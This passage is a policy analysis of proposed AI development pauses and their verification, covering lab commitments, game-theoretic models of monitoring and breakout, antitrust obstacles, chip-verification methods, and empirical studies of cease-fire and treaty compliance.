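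Amodei announced a second, smaller restraint at the same time. For fourteen days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. He wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer, along with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on training or releasing models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A government agency would set those thresholds and could block a release, so the decision would no longer rest with the developer, as it always has under the voluntary policies.

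OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability that would rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparison difficult. A model's skill at prediction also does not show whether it can build a weapon or escape a test. UA.News notes that the proposal does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

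### What an outsider would have to observe

These proposals would need different kinds of evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing a developer. It models a company that divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The rules draw on proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column shows the restraint or proposal from November 2026 closest to each rule.

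| Rule | What the company does | What an outsider must observe | Closest in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserves minimum shares for customers and safety research | How it classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes | None |
| Pause, all compute to customers | Stops both capability and safety research | That no compute trains or improves models | None |
| Pause with safety research | Moves compute from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute does safety work | Anthropic's delay, in part |
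| Lag on research models | Uses only older models for capability research | Which model the researchers use | Anthropic's fourteen-day rule |
| Safety floor | Moves compute from customers to safety research | How it classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes | None |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a cap | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | OpenAI's limits, loosely |

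The lag looks simplest to check because company records should show which model each team used, but an evaluator would also have to decide whether each project counted as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic draws this line for itself, and the same experiment can make a model both more obedient and more useful. Los Alamos drew an equally convenient line in 1959, when it decided that its small nuclear experiments were not weapon tests. The AI Futures Project's example is a lag of nine months, far longer than fourteen days.

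A full pause in research removes the need to classify training runs, because any training would be a breach. Outsiders would still find it hard to confirm, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model repeatedly, which can look much like serving customers. A full pause would also stop safety research, so the company would learn nothing during the pause about making its next model safer.

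A promise to keep risk below a ceiling addresses what people actually want, but nobody can observe risk directly. Gan distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model, which arises each time capability rises, from the risk of a model already in use, which recurs every month. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but not the second. Neither Anthropic's delay nor OpenAI's pauses took existing products away from customers.

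Gan then asks whether a government could promise both to cap risk and to limit delay, so that a rival does not overtake it. In his scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without new safeguards, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes roughly 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the government can accept a 12-month delay, so it has 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any rule.

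His best-known policy starts with a period of pure safety research and then follows the normal path of development. In the model, compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so they are useful for comparing rules but are a poor guide to the actual risk.

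A company could therefore prove that it had kept to the lag or the pause with safety research more easily than it could prove that it had kept to a ceiling. Evaluators like METR's could check both from inside the company by looking at which models the researchers use and what the computers are doing. The public would still depend on the evaluators' summary. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive. That information would show whether the company had kept either rule.

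## Proposals for a mutual AI pause, and how much checking it needs

A developer or a country that pauses alone may only hand the lead to its rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, follows the AI Futures Project in assuming that a rival starting six months behind would need twelve months. In his model, the rival initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, the rival slows down as it catches up because it has fewer discoveries left to pick up.

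A joint pause is better than a lone one mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's model, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A twelve-month pause cuts this to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries pause. But a lone leader loses its lead after twelve months, while the two together could pause for 24 months, cutting the risk to 7 per cent, or for 36 months, cutting it to 2.3 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the other programme carries on, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

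### Promises that wait for others

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

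In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and asked for a way to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Anthropic the first leading laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic's conditions were that several well-funded developers in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. The agreement would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic expected that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats Anthropic's conditions for a joint, verifiable stop as a complex form of arms control.

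Britain's promise to leave Egypt had no outside adjudicator, and Iran's Paris agreement did not say who would decide when the suspension ended. Anthropic identified both problems but did not solve them, and it conceded that no institution yet has the authority and skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a week earlier, and thought its rivals were unlikely to agree. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge because of the same doubt about rivals.

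The offer would still be useful if Anthropic meant it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios has in mind, each company does best by racing while the others pause, so a promise to pause if the others do is not believable without enforcement. But a company that would rather pause with its rivals than race ahead of them needs only to know whether they have paused. Outsiders cannot tell from the offer which kind of company Anthropic is.

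On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives and wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By early August 1,324 people had signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

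The signatories did not promise to change their own work, but a proposal that circulated in 2026 would ask researchers to do so. Each would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, binding only once enough colleagues at the leading American and Chinese laboratories had made the same pledge. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety research. A website would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

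The threshold protects people who sign early. Suppose a researcher values a general halt at 5 and would lose 3 by walking out, through lost pay or a lost job. A researcher who walks out alone loses 3 and achieves nothing. One who signs a threshold pledge gains 2 if enough others sign and loses nothing if they don't, so there is no reason to wait for others to sign first. But once the threshold is reached, a signatory who quietly stays at work while the others leave gets the full 5. The pledge therefore solves the problem of who moves first, though each signatory still controls whether they comply. Anonymous tallies also make it hard for signatories to check on one another. Some would risk more than others. For example, foreign researchers on common American work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

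Nobody has launched the pledge or chosen a threshold, but the July letter gives a rough idea of the support it might attract. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count from the evening of publication, comparing signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The count includes people who do no research, so the share of researchers may be higher. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than leaving work. A walkout would also slow development less each year, since Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code.

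### Whether competitors may agree to stop

Even companies that trusted each other might not be free to agree to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is the standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing products appears to be one.

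Felstead, who works on antitrust law and AI, thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. He considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court might condemn it outright. Each company could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

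A commitment, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties would make a pause believable, but they would also expose it to antitrust law because they help to prove that the competitors had an agreement.

The companies could argue that safety justifies the restriction, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might treat catastrophic risks to the public differently. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if the federal government does not sue.

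He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, state when they would weigh a pause on its merits. A statute requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the law would not be conspiring. He opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. His analysis covers only American law, but the pause Anthropic described would include companies in other countries.

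### Pacing without a contract

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back on AI development without a contract or government order. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

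"Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. A firm at full speed advances faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival will race regardless, a firm that also races adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits. The outcome depends on how these two gains compare with the risk of disaster, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single average rate.

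| Rate of disaster when both race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that waits for safety then gives up little growth. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain and also reduces the danger directly.

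Between the limits, both firms can pace if each would race forever once the other raced. The first section's repeated game used a similar threat, which was weak because the injured side might prefer to accept an apology. Here a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, so it has no reason to forgive. But for the same reason, once a race starts, neither firm can end it by slowing down alone.

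The threat also has to be carried out quickly. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see a rival's model only when it is released, some time after it is built. Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety, firms discount the future at a rate of 3, and α, β and g are as in the first example. By their formulas, pacing is then worth 0.4 times a firm's initial profit flow, and a race about 0.345 times. A firm that secretly speeds up gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but 0.4 if noticing takes about 0.61 time units, and more if it takes longer. Beyond that lag, pacing collapses, because the cheating firm has built a lead that its rival cannot erase. Evaluators inside a company, like METR's at Anthropic, would shorten the lag.

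If each firm kept to a pace because it feared a race, the firms would need no contract. Their restraint would resemble the voluntary pauses that worry Felstead least, although a court might infer an agreement from what the companies said to each other. The model also makes restraint look simpler than it is in other ways, because it has only two firms and safety advances at the same speed however much they spend on it. In the model, a leader that is already far ahead of safety keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

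### The price of deterring a secret advance

Governments can make agreements that antitrust law bars companies from making. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. Gan asks how long two such countries would want to keep their promises.

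In his game, a leader and a follower each choose to pause or to advance secretly. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and they share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if both pause, 0.2 if one advances and 0.4 if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a player's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What a country and its rival do | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
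|---|---|---|
| It advances, the rival waits (breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits, the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 rather than 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer to pause together and get 2.5.

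Monitoring changes the choice by giving the other country a chance to respond. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. The response window is the time before the cheat's lead becomes decisive, twelve months at the start of Gan's example. The chance that the cheat gets through the whole window unnoticed is e^(−12m). If the other country discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth

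1.0 + 2.2e^(−12m),

and complying is worth 2.5. A country complies if e^(−12m) is no more than 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68, so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/12 ≈ 0.032.

Monitoring at this rate would take 31 months on average to catch a cheat, with a 32 per cent chance of doing so within a year. This is enough because a country that complies already gets a payoff of 2.5, and cheating can add only 0.7. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

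Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27m for each country, where m is the level of monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither would accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, the two countries can choose any level between 0.032 and 0.056.

If countries agreed to forfeit money for breaking a pause, that could in principle replace some of the monitoring. But the forfeit might fail. If powerful AI brought enormous growth, a sum that seems large today might seem trivial to the country that had the AI. Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument in *Demonstrating Restraint* about a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but it applies to a pause too.

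### Why the time runs out

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has far more chips than at the start, so it reaches the leader's frozen level in less than half the time. This leaves less time to respond, and the monitoring needed to deter a breach rises in proportion.

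| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for them | Do both still want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No, a race pays 1.0 |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

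Iran's 2003 suspension had a similar gap, because Iran went on making centrifuge parts. An AI pause that covers training but not the building of data centres would let both sides openly keep expanding their computing capacity. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's date would come earlier, at month 10.9, which suggests that a limit on new chips would delay it.

Other terms also affect how long the agreement would hold. If monitoring cost half as much, it would hold to month 31.8. A country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the planned restart at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement would hold only to month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research and could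 verify it, a joint pause would be safer and worth more, and the agreement would hold to month 25.5.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement could start. If the two were equal in capability, a country that cheated would immediately take the lead, so an agreement would be possible only if a short lead were not enough to win. If winning took a twelve-month lead, the agreement would last to month 12.4, but if six months were enough, it could not start.

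### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. His result depends heavily on them. If the leader expected to win 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the agreement would last only to month 2.9. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, breaking out would give the follower no decisive advantage.

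Monitoring makes a pause possible in this game but does not guarantee one. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating, even after both have paid for the inspectors. Deterrence only has to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Even if both paid the most they would accept, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. A government that saw a breakout as a threat to its survival would probably want better odds.

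A higher risk of catastrophe can weaken the agreement. The game assumes that a race carries a 40 per cent risk, while Gan's simulation puts it at 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join a race likely to destroy both countries. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to race would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. At the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement would then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

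The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real findings can be much harder to use, as with the 2020 tremors at Lop Nor, whose cause is still in dispute.

### What inspectors could check, and what they would see

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, like salaries and equipment, but notes that his game leaves out a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify. They argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. If leaked secrets raised Gan's cost of monitoring by about three-quarters, from 27 to 47, no agreement could start. Leaks could also shorten the response window. In his model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's discoveries lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, so inspectors who carried discoveries home would shorten it.

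How much inspectors would see depends on their methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods available for agreements between states that might try hard to cheat.

| What to verify | Methods based on access or existing equipment | Methods that need development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Visiting data centres, counting chips, installing cameras | Chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers |
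| That known chips are not doing a large training run | Checking records of use, limiting the flow of data between groups of chips | Repeating samples of the work in a data centre both sides trust, secure processors attached to the chips |
| That a test was run on the real model | Interviewing staff | Hardware that runs only code both sides approve and can withstand a state's attempts to tamper with it |

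Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Chips are easier to track than hidden data centres because few companies make chips, while a developer can split a training run between many small sites. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help with almost any rule. Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips needs only minor changes to existing equipment. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely within the group but send out only enough for text answers to users, which is too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The survey concentrates on pretraining, and such a limit would probably do less against reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model.

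Most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It might compare what a chip is doing with what its owner has declared, without revealing the work itself. Until such devices exist, they argue, physical access can often serve the same purpose. But Coe and Vaynman's objection is about access. The methods available now put foreign inspectors inside the data centres, and those that would protect secrets are mostly not ready. Khrushchev also refused inspectors because he wanted to protect secrets, and the superpowers then settled for limits they could check from outside.

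Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept the exposure because they think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, is a greater danger. Their draft agreement would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

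Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so besides limiting computation, the draft bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Checking that ban would be much harder than counting chips. A few people can develop an algorithm without using many chips, so inspectors would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and a US–Chinese deal without global enforcement would probably hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up.

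### Limiting the breakout time

In September 2026 an advocate of a pause suggested basing an AI agreement's limit on time, as the 2015 nuclear deal did by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The agreement would aim to permit only models from which a capable, well-funded team would need two to three years to develop dangerous ones. Dangerous models would be those that could improve themselves without human help or help someone attack people with biological weapons. The two-to-three-year target would leave about one year to respond even if the estimate were seriously wrong.

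This approach suits AI because a better model helps its owner build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. A harmless model may therefore be too close to a dangerous one to permit. The authorities could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each developer fewer chips, and could tighten either limit if someone leaked a more efficient way to train models. In Gan's terms, they would adjust the agreement to stop the response window from shrinking.

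The proposal's advocate thinks developers are only one to two years from AI that fully improves itself, so a freeze at today's level would not be enough. He therefore suggests destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6. Capabilities could not be rolled back below those of models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall those weights.

Iran's breakout time was also an estimate, but experts could calculate it from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, both of which inspectors could measure. Inspectors could also count AI chips, and the chip industry has even fewer suppliers than the centrifuge industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But nobody can measure how far a model is from a dangerous one, and the two governments would probably disagree. Destroying weights is also harder to verify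 than removing uranium. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in front of inspectors, whereas a developer could delete a model and keep a copy.

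## What studies of many agreements find

Studying many agreements makes it harder to pick cases that fit a conclusion, such as the Soviet withdrawal from Iran to show that deadlines work or the IRA to show that they don't. Researchers can compare many agreements that had monitors, guarantors or precise terms with many that lacked them. Hardly any of these studies deal specifically with promises to withdraw or pause. They cover cease-fires, treaties, alliances and threats, where the promiser also controls its own compliance. In all of them, governments choose which promises to make and outsiders choose which ones to watch, so agreements with monitors may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to monitoring.

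### Monitors and guarantors

Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) studied 48 cease-fires in wars between states since 1946. She used hazard analysis, which estimates how likely war is to resume at any moment, given that peace has lasted until then. She found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. The terms that helped included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes.

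Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain the news, gives reasons such terms might help. Empty land between two armies makes accidents less likely, a guarantee assures each side of protection, and a commission lets a government respond to a suspected breach without shooting. It also points out that a "buffer zone" occupied by one side's own troops, as in the truce between Israel and Hamas, does not separate the two sides. The same would apply to the strip Israel holds in Lebanon.

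The chief objection comes from Werner and Yuen (2005), who argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that monitors and penalties will often be too weak to restrain a side that thinks another war would bring it better terms. They found that cease-fires produced by outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that peace lasted longer when the battles had gone consistently one way, so that both sides could see what terms to expect. In the first section's inequality, Fortna's terms mostly raise p or add a penalty, while Werner and Yuen focus on g, the gain from breaking the agreement.

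The kind of pressure also seems to matter. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, identified every case of outside pressure in a sample of cease-fires that began between 1914 and 2001, then compared the most similar cases with and without pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, and military pressure with longer peace. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, but it mostly came with diplomatic sanctions, so their effects are hard to separate. Matching also accounts only for differences that a researcher can measure. An outsider that sends troops probably cares more about the outcome than one that sends an envoy, and would presumably keep caring after the cease-fire, which could itself help the peace last.

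If monitored cease-fires fail less often, the reason may be that monitors prevent breaches, or that the United Nations sends them where peace was likely anyway. Suppose that without monitors, 4 of 20 easy cease-fires and 12 of 20 hard ones would fail, and that monitors halve the number of failures wherever they go. If the UN monitors only the hard cases, 6 of them fail, compared with 4 of the easy ones, so monitors look harmful. If it monitors only the easy cases, 2 of them fail, compared with 12 of the hard ones, so monitors appear to prevent five in six failures.

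Fortna therefore examined where peacekeepers go. According to the publisher's summary of her *Peace Time*, states usually invest more in building peace when durable peace is harder to achieve. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, she found that peacekeepers also tended to go to the more difficult cases after civil wars, so a simple comparison of cases with and without peacekeepers would make them look less useful than they are. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, reports her estimate that UN peacekeeping cut the risk of peace breaking down by about 50 per cent between the end of the Cold War and 1999. If war had a 10 per cent chance of resuming each year, peace would collapse within ten years in about 65 per cent of cases. Halving the yearly risk would lower that to 40 per cent.

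Most peacekeepers need the consent of the parties. Yuen argues in separate work that this consent can show whether a cease-fire is precarious, although it does not show whether a party is insincere or merely distrustful. Among the wars where the parties accept them, peacekeepers seem to go to the harder ones. Some of the estimated benefit of peacekeeping may therefore come from the parties' willingness to accept peacekeepers, which researchers cannot assign at random.

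Whether the outsiders are armed also matters. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2014), in *Beyond Keeping Peace*, counted UN personnel and battle deaths in all African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Deaths fell as the number of armed troops rose, but not as the number of police or observers rose. Fortna found that missions relying on consent kept the peace about as well as those with a mandate to use force. The two results are compatible because Fortna studied wars that had stopped, while *Beyond Keeping Peace* studied wars still being fought. Observers can report a breach to people who want to avoid one, but they can do little when both sides are already fighting.

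*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997), a study of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, makes the strongest claim for guarantors. Only 20 per cent of civil wars in that period ended in a negotiated settlement, against 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter argues that this is because rebels who settle must give up their weapons and trust a government that will then control the only army. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the combatants' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

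"Always" rests on few cases, since most of the 41 wars never reached serious negotiations. A government that does not want to fight in someone else's civil war will also volunteer as guarantor when the parties are close to agreement and stay away when they aren't, which would produce a perfect record even if the guarantee added nothing. Some of the reasoning still holds, because a guarantee answers a fear that both sides can sincerely hold. The IRA showed the same fear when it insisted on keeping its weapons while it waited for the British to carry out their part.

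Other researchers have studied whether the parties can do without an outsider. Caplan describes research showing that promises of power-sharing make a settlement more likely to last. He cites Martin's finding that pacts between leaders matter less than regional self-government and proportional shares in the armed forces. That makes sense if control of compliance is the problem, because a president can dismiss a vice-president more easily than he can disarm a third of the army. Caplan also cites Nilsson's finding that a deal signed by every armed group does not necessarily last longer, so the lack of Hezbollah's signature does not by itself doom an agreement about Lebanon.

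The average effect of signing on violence may be small. *Windows of peace*, a working paper that the UN University published in 2023, compared places where the signatories had fought, before and after a cease-fire took effect. It found that the presence of conflict fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 4.6 per cent of the average over the six months around the cease-fire. These figures imply that violence was present in less than 9 per cent of observations, so there was not much to reduce. The effect was larger where there had been recent fighting. The estimate concerns the moment of signing and is little evidence of whether peace lasted.

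### Do states keep the agreements they sign?

Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states tend to keep their treaties because governments negotiate texts that suit them, officials then follow those texts as routine, and reconsidering every decision would take a lot of effort. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes blame ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to carry out large changes more often than deliberate cheating. They therefore favor reporting, dispute settlement and technical help over sanctions, which they consider costly and usually ineffective.

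They give examples from many treaties, but no sample or estimate. Iran's quarrel with the IAEA over the word "suspension" and the unsafe Russian shells in Moldova partly fit their account. But a government can also use ambiguity and incapacity as excuses, as Iran and Russia seem to have done.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that it shows little about cooperation. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states mostly sign shallow agreements, which need no enforcement because breaking them brings little gain. Deeper agreements give their members more reason to cheat, so they need bigger penalties. States may therefore keep nearly all their treaties simply because they avoid promising anything difficult.

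Their evidence also consists mostly of illustrative examples from trade and arms control, and nobody can directly observe what a state would have done without a treaty. But the logic is easy to see in an invented case where 100 governments are asked to promise never to test a nuclear weapon.

| Type of government | Number | Sign | Signatories that keep the promise | Would have tested without it |
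|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to test | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Wants to test | 20 | 5 | 3 | 20 |

Of the 85 signatories, 83 never test, so the compliance rate is 98 per cent. All 15 governments that refused to sign do test. The treaty changed the behaviour of three governments out of 100, but someone who compared the two groups would conclude that it works almost perfectly. This is the selection problem, which arises whenever the states that make a promise are the ones that would have found it easy to keep.

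Researchers disagree about how much one such promise affects what governments do. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII, a promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade. It resembles a pause because a government can resume the restrictions by decree. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted the rule were much less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the Fund discouraged members from accepting until they had removed their restrictions. She modelled the decisions to accept and to comply together, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied by matching governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. The dispute is over whether researchers can observe everything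 that led a government to accept.

The rate of compliance also depends on what counts as a breach. An early study of military alliances found that allies fought alongside each other in only about a quarter of the wars where one might have expected it. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each alliance treaty from 1816 to 1944 had promised and found that states kept their word about three-quarters of the time. Many of the supposed betrayals occurred in wars that the treaty did not cover.

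### What voters do to a leader who breaks a promise

The argument that public promises bind leaders relies on audience costs. Tomz (2007) tested whether these exist in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another and the president either stays out or threatens to use force and then does nothing. Tomz assigned the versions at random, which avoids the selection problem. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made an empty threat, and the penalty grew when he had gone further before backing down.

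Breaking a promise to leave or to pause means using force, or resuming an activity, after saying one wouldn't. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, ran a similar experiment that included presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. These presidents also lost support, but less than those who threatened force and then backed down. Myerson's suspicion that voters care more about resolve than about restraint therefore has some experimental support for the type of promise that matters here. The home audience is a weak enforcer of restraint, though perhaps not a useless one.

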